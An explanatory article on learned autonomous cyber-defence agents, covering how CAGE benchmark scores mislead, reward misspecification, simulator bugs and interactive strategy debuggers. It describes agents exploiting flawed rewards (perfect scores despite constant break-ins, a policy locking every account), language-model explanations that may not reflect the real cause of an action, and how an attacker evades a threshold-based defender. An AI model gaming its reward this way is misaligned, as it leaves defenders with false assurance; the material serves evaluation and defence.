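# Interactive inspection tools for checking learned autonomous cyber-defence agents

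## Learned cyber-defence agents and the problem of checking them

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that protects a computer network by choosing and taking defensive actions, such as blocking traffic, isolating a machine or restoring a server, without asking a person each time. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes it as "a doer, not merely a watcher". Most security tools inspect traffic and files and raise alerts, but leave the harder work of response and recovery to people. Engineers have automated some of that response with hand-written rules, which a colleague can read and dispute. A learned agent instead acquires its responses by practising against simulated attacks, or runs on a language model trained on large amounts of text. In neither case has anyone written down what the agent will do in a given situation.

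Interactive inspection tools let an operator check how a learned agent behaves, at least in the situations the operator thinks to try. The operator can step through an attack, pause it at any moment, and see what the agent had observed, how probable an intrusion was given those observations, and which action the agent was about to take. Almost all the direct evidence about these tools comes from research networks and small demonstrations.

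### One network, two kinds of mistake

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a test network that shows what such an agent has to do. CSLE, the Cyber Security Learning Environment, is an open-source research platform for training defender agents. The network has 31 machines, including a public gateway through which both ordinary clients and the attacker reach the web servers, databases and mail servers behind it. Several of the servers have exploitable vulnerabilities, such as weak passwords and old software with known flaws. An intrusion detection system (IDS) on the gateway raises an alert when traffic matches the pattern of a known attack.

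The agent sees very little of this. Every 30 seconds it receives counts of severe alerts, milder warnings, and login attempts. It gets no direct signal of whether an attacker is inside. The counts tend to run higher during an intrusion, but the ranges overlap because legitimate work also sets off alerts. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trace an intrusion on an eight-machine test network where the break-in adds a single alert on a public web server. An administrator's routine health check then produces a port scan (a probe of which services a machine offers) that looks just like the intruder's reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote session that overlaps with the intruder's.

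At each step, the agent in Hammar's network can either continue, which means leaving the network alone, or stop, which means intervening, for instance by blocking suspicious traffic or diverting it to a decoy machine. It can stop only a fixed number of times. If it waits too long, the attacker moves from server to server, but acting on a false alarm cuts off paying customers.

Responding to false alarms can easily do more harm than missing an attack, so an agent that never missed an attack could still be worse than no agent. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, staged two-hour attacks on a virtual network of 37 machines. They counted penalty points for machines the attacker had compromised and for machines the defender had shut down or cut off. In one set of runs, the attacker headed straight for a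 payroll server while simulated employees went about their work. Doing nothing led to a total of about 2,900 points. The most aggressive learned agent halved the damage from the attack, to about 1,400 points, but its total was 13,200 because it kept disabling healthy machines in response to false alerts. Human operators, working from the same alerts on a dashboard, totalled about 3,000. These totals depend on the weights the researchers chose, and this scenario gave a high weight to keeping services available.

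### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. One complete run of a scenario, from first time step to last, is an episode. The rule that the agent ends up with, which turns what it has observed into an action or into probabilities over actions, is its policy. (Hammar and some others say "strategy".)

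Since the agent pursues only the reward, the designer has to express the whole purpose of the defence in it. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a guide that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, give a typical scheme: −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one, +0.1 for leaving things alone. Hammar's reward for the gateway network has the same logic, with L standing for the number of stops available:

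| | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | R_sla | R_sla + R_int / L |
| **Stop** | 0 | R_st / L |

R_sla is a positive reward for keeping the service up, R_int is a negative reward for the loss an intrusion causes, and R_st is a positive reward for acting against a real intrusion. A needless stop earns nothing, so the agent forgoes the service reward. Using the last stop ends the episode and any further reward, so a false alarm loses the most reward when it triggers the final stop too early.

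### The hidden state and the belief

The formal model behind this is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP: a model of step-by-step decisions in which the true situation, the state, is hidden and the agent receives only noisy signals of it. Hammar defines the gateway problem by nine components, ⟨S, A, f, r, γ, b₁, T, O, z⟩:

- S is the set of states: 0 for no intrusion, 1 for an intrusion under way, and an end state. A is the set of actions, stop and continue.
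- f(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. While the network is clean, an intrusion begins at each step with probability p, which Hammar sets to 0.01. At 30 seconds a step, that makes an average wait of 50 minutes.
- r is the reward in the table. The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that lie further off. At Hammar's value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.
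- b₁ gives the starting probabilities (here, certainly no intrusion), and T is the step at which the episode ends.
- O is the set of possible observations, here the triples of counts, and z(o|s) is the probability of seeing observation o in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent does not know the present state, so it has to rely on the history of what has happened so far. Hammar and Stadler (2022) write this history in *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies* as h_t = (ρ₁, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where ρ₁ is another symbol for the starting probabilities and the rest are past actions and observations. The policy π(a|h) is the probability of taking action a after history h. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

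A history can grow long, and the belief condenses it. The belief b is the probability, given all the signals so far, that an intrusion is under way. It changes in two moves. Before the new counts arrive, the chance that an intrusion has begun in the meantime raises it to q = b + (1 − b)p. Then Bayes' rule takes account of the observation:

b′ = q·z(o|1) / [q·z(o|1) + (1 − q)·z(o|0)]

Suppose a certain burst of alerts is ten times as likely during an intrusion as in normal traffic (an invented figure). Starting from b = 0, one burst raises the belief only to about 9 per cent, because intrusions are rare. A second burst in a row raises it to 53 per cent and a third to 92. One of the simple rules that Hammar uses for comparison blocks traffic once the belief passes 75 per cent, so here it would block traffic after the third burst.

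The belief is a quantity in the model. A neural network policy, a large adjustable formula that turns measurements into action probabilities, need not calculate it. A belief of 92 per cent on an operator's screen shows what the evidence implied under the model, which may or may not have affected the network's choice of action.

### Why agents train in a simulator

An agent that learns by trial and error must make at least thousands of errors, which nobody wants on a working network. Training on a realistic copy of the network would be too slow. Hammar notes that an attack or a reconfiguration can take several minutes in a digital twin (a virtual copy that runs the same kinds of software as the real network), but only milliseconds in a simulator that represents the whole process as a draw from a probability distribution. Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents on two million simulated steps,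 which would have taken almost two years on their virtual network at one decision every 30 seconds.

In Hammar's procedure, scripted attackers and clients first run on the twin while monitors record the alerts in 30-second samples. Hammar uses 21,000 of these samples to estimate z, the link between hidden state and visible counts, and builds the simulator around the estimate. The agent trains in the simulator, and the finished policy is then tested on the twin, where it receives live alerts and its actions affect running software. If it does badly, the operator gathers more data and repeats the process.

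The simulator is a simplification, and a policy can come to depend on its quirks. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early test of CybORG, a widely used simulator from the Australian defence department, in which policies trained in simulation had a success rate of only 66 per cent on the matching emulated network. Their own agent trains directly on emulated machines within three days, but it does most of its practising inside a predictive model learned from those machines, which is itself a form of simulation.

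### Defenders built on language models

A large language model can also serve as a defender. Developers give it written instructions and a set of tools, such as a command that isolates a machine. The model reads alerts and logs as text, writes out some reasoning and issues a command. The notation still loosely fits, with the history as the text in the model's context and the action as its next tool call. Unlike the RL agent, which learns one task from scratch through reward, the language model starts with broad knowledge and may never have practised on this network or any like it.

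Researchers disagree about whether RL agents or language-model agents are the better starting point. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on strengthening networks by replaying attacks against them, describes RL agents as opaque and hard to move between environments. It credits language-model agents with easing both problems, since they bring general knowledge and can explain their actions in words. Hicks and colleagues see an advantage in RL agents' lack of prior knowledge, because attackers often exploit the assumptions of a system's designers, and an agent that learns only from interaction does not inherit those assumptions. A language model's explanation of an action is also generated text, and it can be plausible without matching what produced the action.

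### Why reading the code is not enough

An organisation will want to check an agent before giving it the power to disconnect the organisation's servers. With ordinary software, a second engineer reads the code. The code for an RL policy is short and only multiplies the inputs by stored numbers, adds the results, and turns them into probabilities. A reviewer could confirm every line and still have no idea when the agent will shut the gateway. Some of the networks in CSLE have a single hidden layer of 64 units. With three alert counts as inputs and two actions as outputs, such a network would hold 386 stored numbers. That is tiny by current standards, but no single number represents a rule such as "block after two severe alerts". Nyberg and colleagues say they can analyse their agents' actions but cannot directly interpret the behaviour that the policies encode.

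Engineers can review a language-model defender more fully because they can read its instructions and, more usefully, its permissions, which determine what it can do. Its choice among the permitted actions depends on billions of learned numbers and on the exact wording of the logs. Many such systems also pick their output partly at random, so the same logs can lead to different actions.

When code is too complicated to follow by reading, programmers can run it in a debugger. Suppose an invoicing program charges one customer twice. The programmer sets a breakpoint, which halts the program at a chosen line, then steps through one instruction at a time while watching the running total. If the total jumps on the third step, the programmer can trace the fault to a line and correct it. Hammar and Stadler applied this idea to security policies with a tool that lets a user continue or halt an episode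 at any time step and inspect the quantities of interest. An operator who catches a false alarm this way, however, finds no faulty line to correct, and the usual repair is to train the agent again.

### What is in use

In 2023, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute in London found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use. The experts they interviewed wanted any future system to log its decisions and the reasons for them, and to show its operators enough to follow what was going on.

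The pressure to automate has since grown. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 security alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. (A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks.) In December 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, called for faster containment of intrusions carried out by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). However, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026) warns that adversaries could exploit automated decisions.

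Commercial products now act on their own within narrow limits. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber released an AI agent that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Most organisations keep a person in the loop. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 14 per cent of security professionals said that AI in their operations centre could take some remedial actions independently, 70 per cent that it could act only with human approval, and 13 per cent that it only made recommendations. Among executives, 18 per cent said it could act independently, which Darktrace suspects is an overestimate. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 responses, found that 79 per cent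 of centres had AI or machine-learning tools but only 36 per cent had a defined place for them in the workflow. These surveys cover all kinds of AI and do not show how many of the tools choose their responses by a learned policy.

Defender agents trained by RL, the kind for which researchers built the first debuggers, are still confined to research. Hammar has not tried the CSLE policies in a production environment, for safety and operational reasons. The "operational networks" in Du and Kiekintveld's subtitle are emulated machines with scripted attackers and simulated users. The British defence laboratory Dstl has gone somewhat further, moving an agent from a simulator to a test system that includes physical hardware. According to Hicks and colleagues, this had some success and took a great deal of engineering. Nyberg and colleagues, whose best agent beat a hand-written rule on overall cost,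 judge their approach "still far from being practical" for a real organisation, chiefly because false alerts easily mislead it.

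## What average scores leave out

Researchers usually judge a defender agent by its mean reward, which they calculate by running the finished policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated episodes and averaging the total reward per episode. The most widely used tests of this kind are the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests in defending a network simulated in CybORG. Entrants submit trained agents, and the organisers run them against scripted attackers and rank them by average reward.

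An average score makes agents easy to compare, but agents with the same average can behave very differently. The score also depends on the reward and the simulator, as well as on the agent.

### The CAGE 2 network and its reward

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2, which simulates a small factory's network. The network has 13 machines in three zones: user workstations, enterprise servers that support them, and an operational zone with the server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts every episode in full control of one workstation, and the defender cannot evict it from that machine. To do serious harm, the attacker must go through the enterprise zone to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

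At each step the agent picks one of 145 actions. It can analyse a machine, remove an intruder who does not yet have full control, restore a machine to a clean state, or plant a decoy service that wastes the attacker's time. The reward for the step is:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − c − 10i

Here h is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control (the −1 excludes the workstation that the defender cannot recover), and s is the same count for servers. The term c is 1 if the agent restores a machine, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Every term is a penalty, so the best possible total is zero.

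The organisers used three attackers. B-line starts with knowledge of the network and goes straight for the operational server, while Meander takes over one zone at a time. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the agent leaves a quiet network alone. Each agent faced each attacker for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps), and its final score was the sum of the averages. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) report in *Beyond CAGE* that the winning entry scored −54.57 and their own, which came second, scored −57.14. A defender that did nothing scored −3,112.

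### Equal averages, unequal risks

Two hypothetical policies could each lose an average of 20 points in 100-step episodes of CAGE 2. Policy A loses 20 every time, mostly by restoring machines too readily. Policy B loses 10 in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other it overlooks the intruder and loses 1,010. In that episode it has in effect failed to protect the factory, since a defender that did nothing lost 1,134 on average against the B-line attacker.

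| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 99 episodes out of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Loss in the remaining episode | 20 | 1,010 |
| Mean loss | 20 | 20 |
| Median loss | 20 | 10 |
| Mean loss in the worst 5 per cent of episodes | 20 | 210 |

The means are identical, and B looks like the better defender by the median. Only the last row, a measure called conditional value at risk, shows B's weakness.

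Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found something similar in trained agents. They used MiniCAGE, a faster rewrite of CAGE 2, to train 25 agents on each of several reward functions, and evaluated them over 1,000 episodes. One group learned from the standard CAGE 2 reward and another from a much simpler "sparse" reward, which gave +1 for a step with no machines compromised and the attacker in the user zone, −1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server, and 0 otherwise.

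On the standard reward, the two groups scored almost the same, with the standard agents averaging −0.99 a step and the sparse-reward agents −1.01. Yet the attacker disrupted the operational server 2.56 times per episode against the sparse-reward agents and only 0.03 times against the standard agents. The standard agents restored machines about 86 times in 100 steps, losing one point each time, which accounts for most of their loss. The sparse-reward agents restored machines 75 times and lost about another 26 points to the disruptions. As with policy B, their median score was better (−0.96 against −1.09). These figures pool 25 agents, so they do not show whether a few badly trained agents let most of the disruptions through or whether all of them failed occasionally.

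It isn't obvious which group an organisation should prefer. The attacker gained full control of enterprise machines about 22 times per episode against the standard agents, compared with 3 times against the sparse-reward group. Bates and colleagues doubt that anyone could defend a real network by sacrificing its enterprise machines to protect one server. They recommend sparse rewards, which generally left fewer machines compromised in their tests, though a factory owner might still choose the agents that kept the factory running.

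Some events don't affect the score. In Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator that the same researchers used, the attacker normally moves first, the defender responds, and the simulator calculates the reward at the end of the step. One group of agents received +1 for every step that ended with a clean network, and scored a perfect 100 in 100-step episodes by restoring a machine at every step, even though the attacker broke in at nine steps out of ten.

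The researchers count such break-ins as the number of machines compromised during a step or the number still compromised at its end, whichever is larger. By this measure, the agents with perfect scores averaged 0.9 compromised machines. That was the best possible result with the attacker moving first, so the policy was sound, but the perfect scores did not reflect the constant break-ins. When the researchers randomised who moved first, the average for agents trained on the same reward rose to 6.9.

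### Similar scores, different strategies

Kiely and colleagues also looked at what the leading CAGE 2 entries had learned to do. The scores below are given as 95 per cent confidence intervals for 100-step episodes.

| | Main approach | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Analyse machines and remove the intruder early | −14.01 to −13.51 | −16.84 to −16.35 |
| Agent 2 | Plant decoys, mainly of four types | −11.78 to −11.01 | −19.71 to −19.05 |
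| Agent 3 | Plant decoys of six types | −13.17 to −12.39 | −17.94 to −17.36 |

The scores are close, but the strategies have different weak points. Agent 1 has to identify the machine under attack before the intruder gains full control of it. A decoy defence depends on planting the right decoy on the right machine, because each type of decoy works only with certain operating systems.

Wolk and colleagues, whose entry was Agent 2, tested how much this matters. When they swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers without changing the attack path, their agent's total score fell from −57 to −172, probably because the decoys it had learned to plant no longer suited the machines. When they instead rearranged four workstations, the same agent fell to −166, much worse than a simpler agent from the same team, which had come tenth in the contest and dropped only from −73 to −95.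 They consider such mismatches less likely in practice than an unknown attack path, which lowered the scores far less.

Action counts are not enough to show what an agent has learned, either. Kiely and colleagues charted how often each agent used each type of action, and Agent 1 and Agent 5 looked much alike. The researchers decline to call the two strategies similar because the charts leave out what the agents had observed when they acted. Two agents might each restore a machine ten times per episode, one after clear signs of an intrusion and the other at random.

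### What a CAGE 4 score is made of

In CAGE 4, a team of five agents defends a larger network, and actions take time. For example, restoring a machine occupies an agent for five steps. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They first reproduced both published scores, then ran each defender through 100 episodes of 500 steps on the same set of simulated networks and recorded what the simulator did at every step.

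On these runs KEEP scored −187 and H-MARL −136, a gap of 51 points. The simulator deducts one point for every restore, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. These penalties make up 41 per cent of KEEP's loss. KEEP restores about twice as often as H-MARL, which accounts for 40 of the 51 points, so the gap mostly doesn't reflect a difference in how well the two keep intruders out.

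A second quirk of the simulator affects agents that are still busy with an earlier action. If a new order arrives, the simulator discards it without an error message, but still deducts the penalty from the score if the order is a restore. Both defenders avoid this by checking whether an agent is free. When the auditors switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell by 146 points, although the actions carried out were identical at every step of all 100 episodes.

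Scores also depend heavily on chance. Both defenders sample their actions from the probabilities that the policy assigns. The official evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network, but not those that determine the agents' choices. For KEEP, these choices and their consequences produced 89 per cent of the variation between episodes (confidence interval 72 to almost 100). The average over 100 episodes therefore has a standard error of about 6.3 points, while only 4.65 points separate first and second place on the official leaderboard. If those entries are as noisy as KEEP, their order could easily be due to chance.

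When KEEP always took its most probable action, its score dropped from −187 to −552. An inspection tool that showed only the most probable action at each step would therefore give a poor idea of how this defender normally behaves.

The choice of attacker mattered even more. With both agents unchanged, KEEP's score fell to −1,116 and H-MARL's to −843 against a scripted attacker that concentrates on disruption.

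Rice and colleagues had built their recorder to study how much a supervisor adds to a learned defender, and the discarded orders had misled them as well. Their scripted supervisor ordered restores on compromised machines. At first it recovered 49 per cent of the extra damage from the disruptive attacker with KEEP but only 14 per cent with H-MARL, which suggested that H-MARL was harder to direct. The step-by-step record showed that KEEP had carried out only 60 per cent of its orders and H-MARL only 36 per cent. Once the supervisor waited for agents to be free, it recovered 67 per cent with KEEP and 59 per cent with H-MARL. The challenge's own log would not have revealed the problem, because it shows a discarded order as "Sleep" and omits both the reward at each step and the true state of the network.

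The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders, so its percentages may not carry over to other simulators. Its method would.

### When the simulator is wrong

CAGE 2 had faults of its own. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, catalogued bugs in its simulator and released a corrected version:

- The simulator misidentified one decoy, which imitates the file-transfer program Vsftpd, as a decoy for the web server Apache.
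- Another decoy, Femitter, could not be removed from a machine.
- Some attacks failed on machines where they should have worked.
- Only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine.
- On some machines, the agent's observations often missed an intrusion.

Emerson and colleagues think that many of these bugs influenced what agents learned. The Femitter decoy is a possible example. Kiely and colleagues found that several contest entries relied on it, including Agent 2 when it faced B-line. Agents may well have learned to use this decoy because nothing can remove it, though neither paper tests that explanation.

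Errors in setting up the problem appear to be common. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply RL to security and found modelling errors, some of them minor, in 35 per cent. Two thirds of the papers did too little to check whether their results would hold if the agent were retrained. Only seven concern autonomous cyber defence, so these figures describe RL in security more broadly.

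### Which faults an operator could see

An agent can score well even when its policy is bad, its reward is badly chosen or the simulator is broken. Each problem needs a different fix, and stepping through an episode exposes some of them better than others.

An inspection tool is most useful when the policy is bad. If the policy misses an intruder, an operator who opens the relevant episode can watch the alerts accumulate and the estimated probability of an intrusion rise while the agent fails to respond. The operator can then train the agent further on similar attacks.

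If the reward is badly chosen, more training makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a policy that earns a high score by locking every user account. Anyone who watched a single episode would see that this defence is useless, but subtler mistakes are harder to spot this way. In CAGE 2, restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving a server in the attacker's hands for one step, or a workstation for ten. Bates and colleagues suspect that this is why agents trained on the standard reward made 57 of their 86 restores on enterprise machines and only 16 on workstations, although the attacker has to come through the workstations. No single restore looks like a mistake, so the pattern appears only when someone counts them. A tool that displayed the reward for each step would at least let an operator question the penalties.

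A broken simulator can mislead the operator as easily as the agent. If the screen shows only what the agent observed and which action it chose, a faulty observation looks correct. The tool also has to show which action the simulator carried out and the true state of the network. An operator could then see that the agent chose a Vsftpd decoy but the simulator deployed an Apache one. A missed intrusion would be harder to recognise as a bug, because real sensors miss intrusions too. The operator would have to notice that the misses kept happening on the same machines. These checks are possible only in a simulator or test network, where someone can look up the true state.

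### What scores do better

Scores can cover far more episodes than a person has time to read. The CAGE 2 evaluation runs each agent through 9,000 episodes, or 540,000 steps, which would take a person 1,500 hours to read at ten seconds per step. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen episodes of policy B would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

An average can sometimes be conclusive. Almost every CAGE 2 entry scored exactly zero, the maximum, against the Sleep attacker, so none of those episodes can have contained a needless restore. A perfect average rules out only events that affect the reward, as the constant break-ins in Yawning Titan show, but for those events it is stronger evidence than any number of episodes a person could watch.

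Better statistics also reveal much of what the average reward leaves out. Counting disruptions separated the two groups of agents in MiniCAGE, and testing on new networks exposed the weakness of Agent 2. Hicks and colleagues recommend reporting which machines the attacker reaches, how often, by what kind of attack, and where on the network the agent is most active. They also recommend training each agent several times from different random starting points, since a single training run may have been lucky.

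An operator can also use scores to find the episodes worth reading. In 1,000 episodes, policy B would fail about ten times. Sorting the episodes by loss would put those ten at the top of the list, worst first.

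## How a strategy debugger works, with a worked intrusion

Once an operator has chosen an episode, a strategy debugger lets them step through it. Researchers had built similar tools for RL in general before Hammar and Stadler built theirs for network defence. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) presented Vizarel, which shows the numbers an agent receives next to a picture of the same moment, such as a pendulum's angle beside an image of the pendulum. More recently, in *RLInspect*, Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024) trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, and their tool linked a drop in performance to a stretch of training in which the corrections to the neural network had shrunk almost to nothing. Both tools mainly serve researchers who want to repair the training, whereas the operator of a defender agent has a finished policy and wants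 to know how it will behave under attack.

### The parts of the system

Hammar and Stadler built their 2022 system around the training procedure described earlier. A database stores the measurements from the digital twin. A server program keeps the trained policy in memory and handles requests from a web page in the operator's browser. At each time step, the page can fetch the recorded measurements and the action the policy would take in response. The operator can also step through an episode from the simulator.

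The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, and an operator can learn more from these probabilities than from the actions alone. If the agent did not intervene at step 12, a list of its actions would look the same whether the probability of intervening had been 2 or 49 per cent.

The left half of the screen shows the defender's view. One plot traces the belief and the probability of a defensive action over time, and another shows the distribution of the alert and login counts. The right half shows the attacker's view on a map of the network. The agent never has access to this half. The operator can match a burst of alerts on the left with what the attacker was doing at that moment, but only because the researchers staged the attack and know every move in it.

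The tool's successor is a page in CSLE's web interface. *The Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE)* (2026), the supplement to Hammar's main paper, calls it the strategy debugger. It has the same two halves, and the attacker's half shows only what the attacker knows about the network. Other pages let the operator monitor a digital twin as it runs or manage simulations. Hammar compared CSLE with 18 other platforms for training security agents and found that none of the others had a management system for automating experiments and debugging policies. The comparison did not include CybORGView, a newer tool that works with one of those platforms.

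The two versions differ in how the belief relates to the action. In the 2022 demonstration, the neural network received the measurements, not the belief, so the belief and action curves could diverge. The belief might climb to 90 per cent while the probability of intervening stayed near zero. In the CSLE supplement's description of the gateway problem, the belief is the policy's input. A bad decision there must come from a faulty belief or a faulty response to it, and the debugger shows which.

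### From log lines to an observation

The agent receives only three numbers, which several programs produce from events on the network. The CSLE supplement follows one attack through this process. An attacker tries to guess the administrator's password on a server, and the server's log fills with failed logins about a second apart. Snort, the network's intrusion detection system, raises alerts such as "Potential SSH Brute Force". (SSH is a standard way to log in to a machine remotely.) Monitoring programs send the log data and alerts to a shared queue, and another program adds them up over a fixed interval. The agent might then receive (1, 9, 4), for one severe alert, nine warnings and four login attempts.

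Most of the information a human investigator would want has been lost by this point. The agent cannot tell which server is under attack, where the attack comes from or which rules raised the alerts. It can manage without these details because it decides only when to act, and the order of the actions is fixed.

An operator who wants to know why the agent reacted to (1, 9, 4) has to look elsewhere. On a test network, the attacker's view shows whether an attack was under way. If there was no attack, the explanation is in the logs, and may be that an employee kept mistyping a password. CSLE keeps its monitoring data in a searchable database for such queries. Without this link to the original events, a debugger would show that the agent had overreacted but give little idea of what to change.

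### From the observation to the belief

How far the belief should move depends on the likelihood ratio, r, which is how many times as likely these counts are during an intrusion as in normal traffic. If (1, 9, 4) turned up in 3 per cent of intervals during an intrusion and 0.5 per cent of normal ones, r would be 6. A value above 1 is evidence of an intrusion, a value below 1 is evidence against it, and a value of 1 is not evidence either way.

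The belief update is easier to follow in odds than in probabilities. The odds of an intrusion are x = b/(1 − b), so a belief of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. At each step the new odds are:

x′ = r(x + p)/(1 − p)

This is the earlier formula for b′ in another form. Adding p and dividing by 1 − p accounts for a possible new intrusion, and multiplying by r accounts for the signal.

Suppose an episode starts with certainty that no intruder is present (x = 0), and the agent receives four alarming signals in a row, each with r = 6. The start probability p = 0.01 and the blocking threshold of 0.75 are the CSLE values given earlier. The likelihood ratios here and below are invented.

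| Step | Odds of an intrusion | Belief | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.30 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 0.94 | almost 1 |

The last column uses a formula from Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, the paper that worked out the theory behind the gateway problem. A plain threshold rule switches abruptly from "continue" to "stop" at 0.75. Their training method needs a policy that changes smoothly, so they replace the jump with a steep curve:

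probability of stopping = 1 / (1 + (x/x_α)^−20)

Here x_α is the threshold expressed as odds, which is 3 in this example. The probability is one half at the threshold, below 1 per cent at a belief of 0.70 and above 99 per cent at 0.80, so the policy behaves almost like the abrupt rule.

An operator who halted the episode at step 3 would find the agent close to acting. It would probably wait for one more signal, and the operator could consider whether waiting another 30 seconds is acceptable. In the 2021 experiments, the most skilled scripted attacker needed four steps to scan the network, exploit a server, log in and install a backdoor.

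Quiet signals have the opposite effect. If every signal has r = 0.5, the belief settles at about 0.01. It never returns to zero, because an intrusion could begin at any step.

The formula also shows how a patient attacker could stay below the threshold. Suppose an intruder causes an alarming signal (r = 6) in one interval out of four and the other three are quiet (r = 0.5). The belief rises after each alarming signal and falls during the quiet intervals, and it never exceeds about 0.34, however long the intrusion lasts. If the intruder causes an alarming signal in one interval out of three, the belief eventually crosses 0.75. An operator could find this weakness by stepping through attacks at different speeds, although a short calculation is enough here.

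These results depend on the estimates of r, which come from 21,000 measured intervals. Common combinations of counts appear often enough for a good estimate, but a rare one might appear once or never. If r were calculated directly from the observed frequencies, a combination that occurred during staged intrusions but never in normal traffic would have an infinite r and push the belief straight to 1. A sudden jump to certainty in the debugger is therefore a reason to check how many samples were used to estimate r.

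### When a threshold is the best policy

Hammar and Stadler proved in their 2021 paper that, under certain conditions, no policy can do better than responding whenever the belief passes a fixed level.

The simplest case is an agent with a single stop. It earns the highest possible expected reward by stopping when b ≥ α*, for some threshold α*, and continuing otherwise. The standard argument compares two expected rewards as functions of the belief b. The reward for stopping is a straight line, because it is a weighted average of the reward with an intrusion and the reward without one. The reward under the best possible policy is a convex curve (one that never bends downwards) that never falls below this line. Stopping is best wherever the two touch, and because the curve is convex, they can touch only along one unbroken stretch. That stretch includes b = 1, since waiting gains nothing once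 an intrusion is certain, so it runs from some value α* up to 1.

With several stops, stopping no longer ends the episode, so its value need not be a straight line. The proof then requires a further condition, total positivity of order 2 (TP2). For any two observations o and o′, where o′ is the higher, it demands that:

z(o|0) · z(o′|1) ≥ z(o|1) · z(o′|0)

If a higher count is always at least as strong a sign of an intrusion as a lower one, the best policy has one threshold for each number of stops remaining. These thresholds satisfy α₁* ≥ α₂* ≥ … ≥ α_L*, where α₁* applies when one stop is left, so the agent should require the strongest evidence before using its last stop.

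This ordering suits the network in the 2021 experiments. The first stop revokes user certificates, which recovers accounts the attacker has taken over. The second blocks internet addresses the intrusion detection system has flagged. The third blocks all incoming traffic, including customer traffic.

TP2 could fail on a real network. If a nightly backup set off thousands of alerts and a typical intruder only dozens, a very high count would be weaker evidence of an intrusion than a moderate one. The theorem also assumes the model is right. In the model, an intrusion is equally likely to start at any step, continues until the defender has used all the required stops, and produces alerts with known probabilities. The attacker follows a fixed script and does not adapt to the defender.

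Where the theorem applies, it can remove much of the need for a debugger. Hammar and Stadler's training method, T-SPSA, searches only for the thresholds. It nudges each one up or down at random, runs one simulated episode with those nudges and another with the opposite nudges, and moves the thresholds towards whichever set earned more reward. For an agent with three stops, the resulting policy is three numbers that anyone can read. The remaining risk is that the belief compared with these numbers may be wrong, since it is only as accurate as the model used to compute it.

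An operator can use the theorem to check a neural network policy. With the same number of stops left, a higher belief should not make the agent less likely to stop. If the agent intervenes at a belief of 0.4 but not at 0.6, it has probably learned something worse than a threshold rule. Before blaming the training, the operator should also consider whether the theorem's conditions hold on the defended network.

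### What the demonstration found

Hammar and Stadler tried out their 2022 system by stepping through an attack on the gateway network, and they report three observations.

When the attacker ran a port scan, the alert counts jumped and the agent took defensive action with high probability. A designer would hope for this behaviour, though a port scan is about the noisiest thing an intruder can do.

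When the attacker used a ping scan instead, the agent did not detect it. A ping scan sends a short message to each address to see which machines reply, without probing their services. Hammar and Stadler saw no change in the agent's measurements. They had noted in their 2021 paper that ping scans set off fewer alerts than port scans, and that measurements during attacks by the two more skilled attackers mostly overlapped with those from normal traffic.

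The agent receives the same measurements with and without a scan, so it has no basis for responding differently. The policy is not at fault, and more training on the same measurements would not help. The designer would have to add a sensor that detects ping scans or accept that the agent can react only to later stages of the attack. The debugger makes the problem visible by showing, side by side, the attacker's moves and the defender's measurements, which do not change.

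The last observation was a false alarm, in which the agent mistook ordinary client traffic for an attack and took defensive actions. This happened, for instance, when the attacker stayed passive for a long time. Hammar and Stadler do not explain why.

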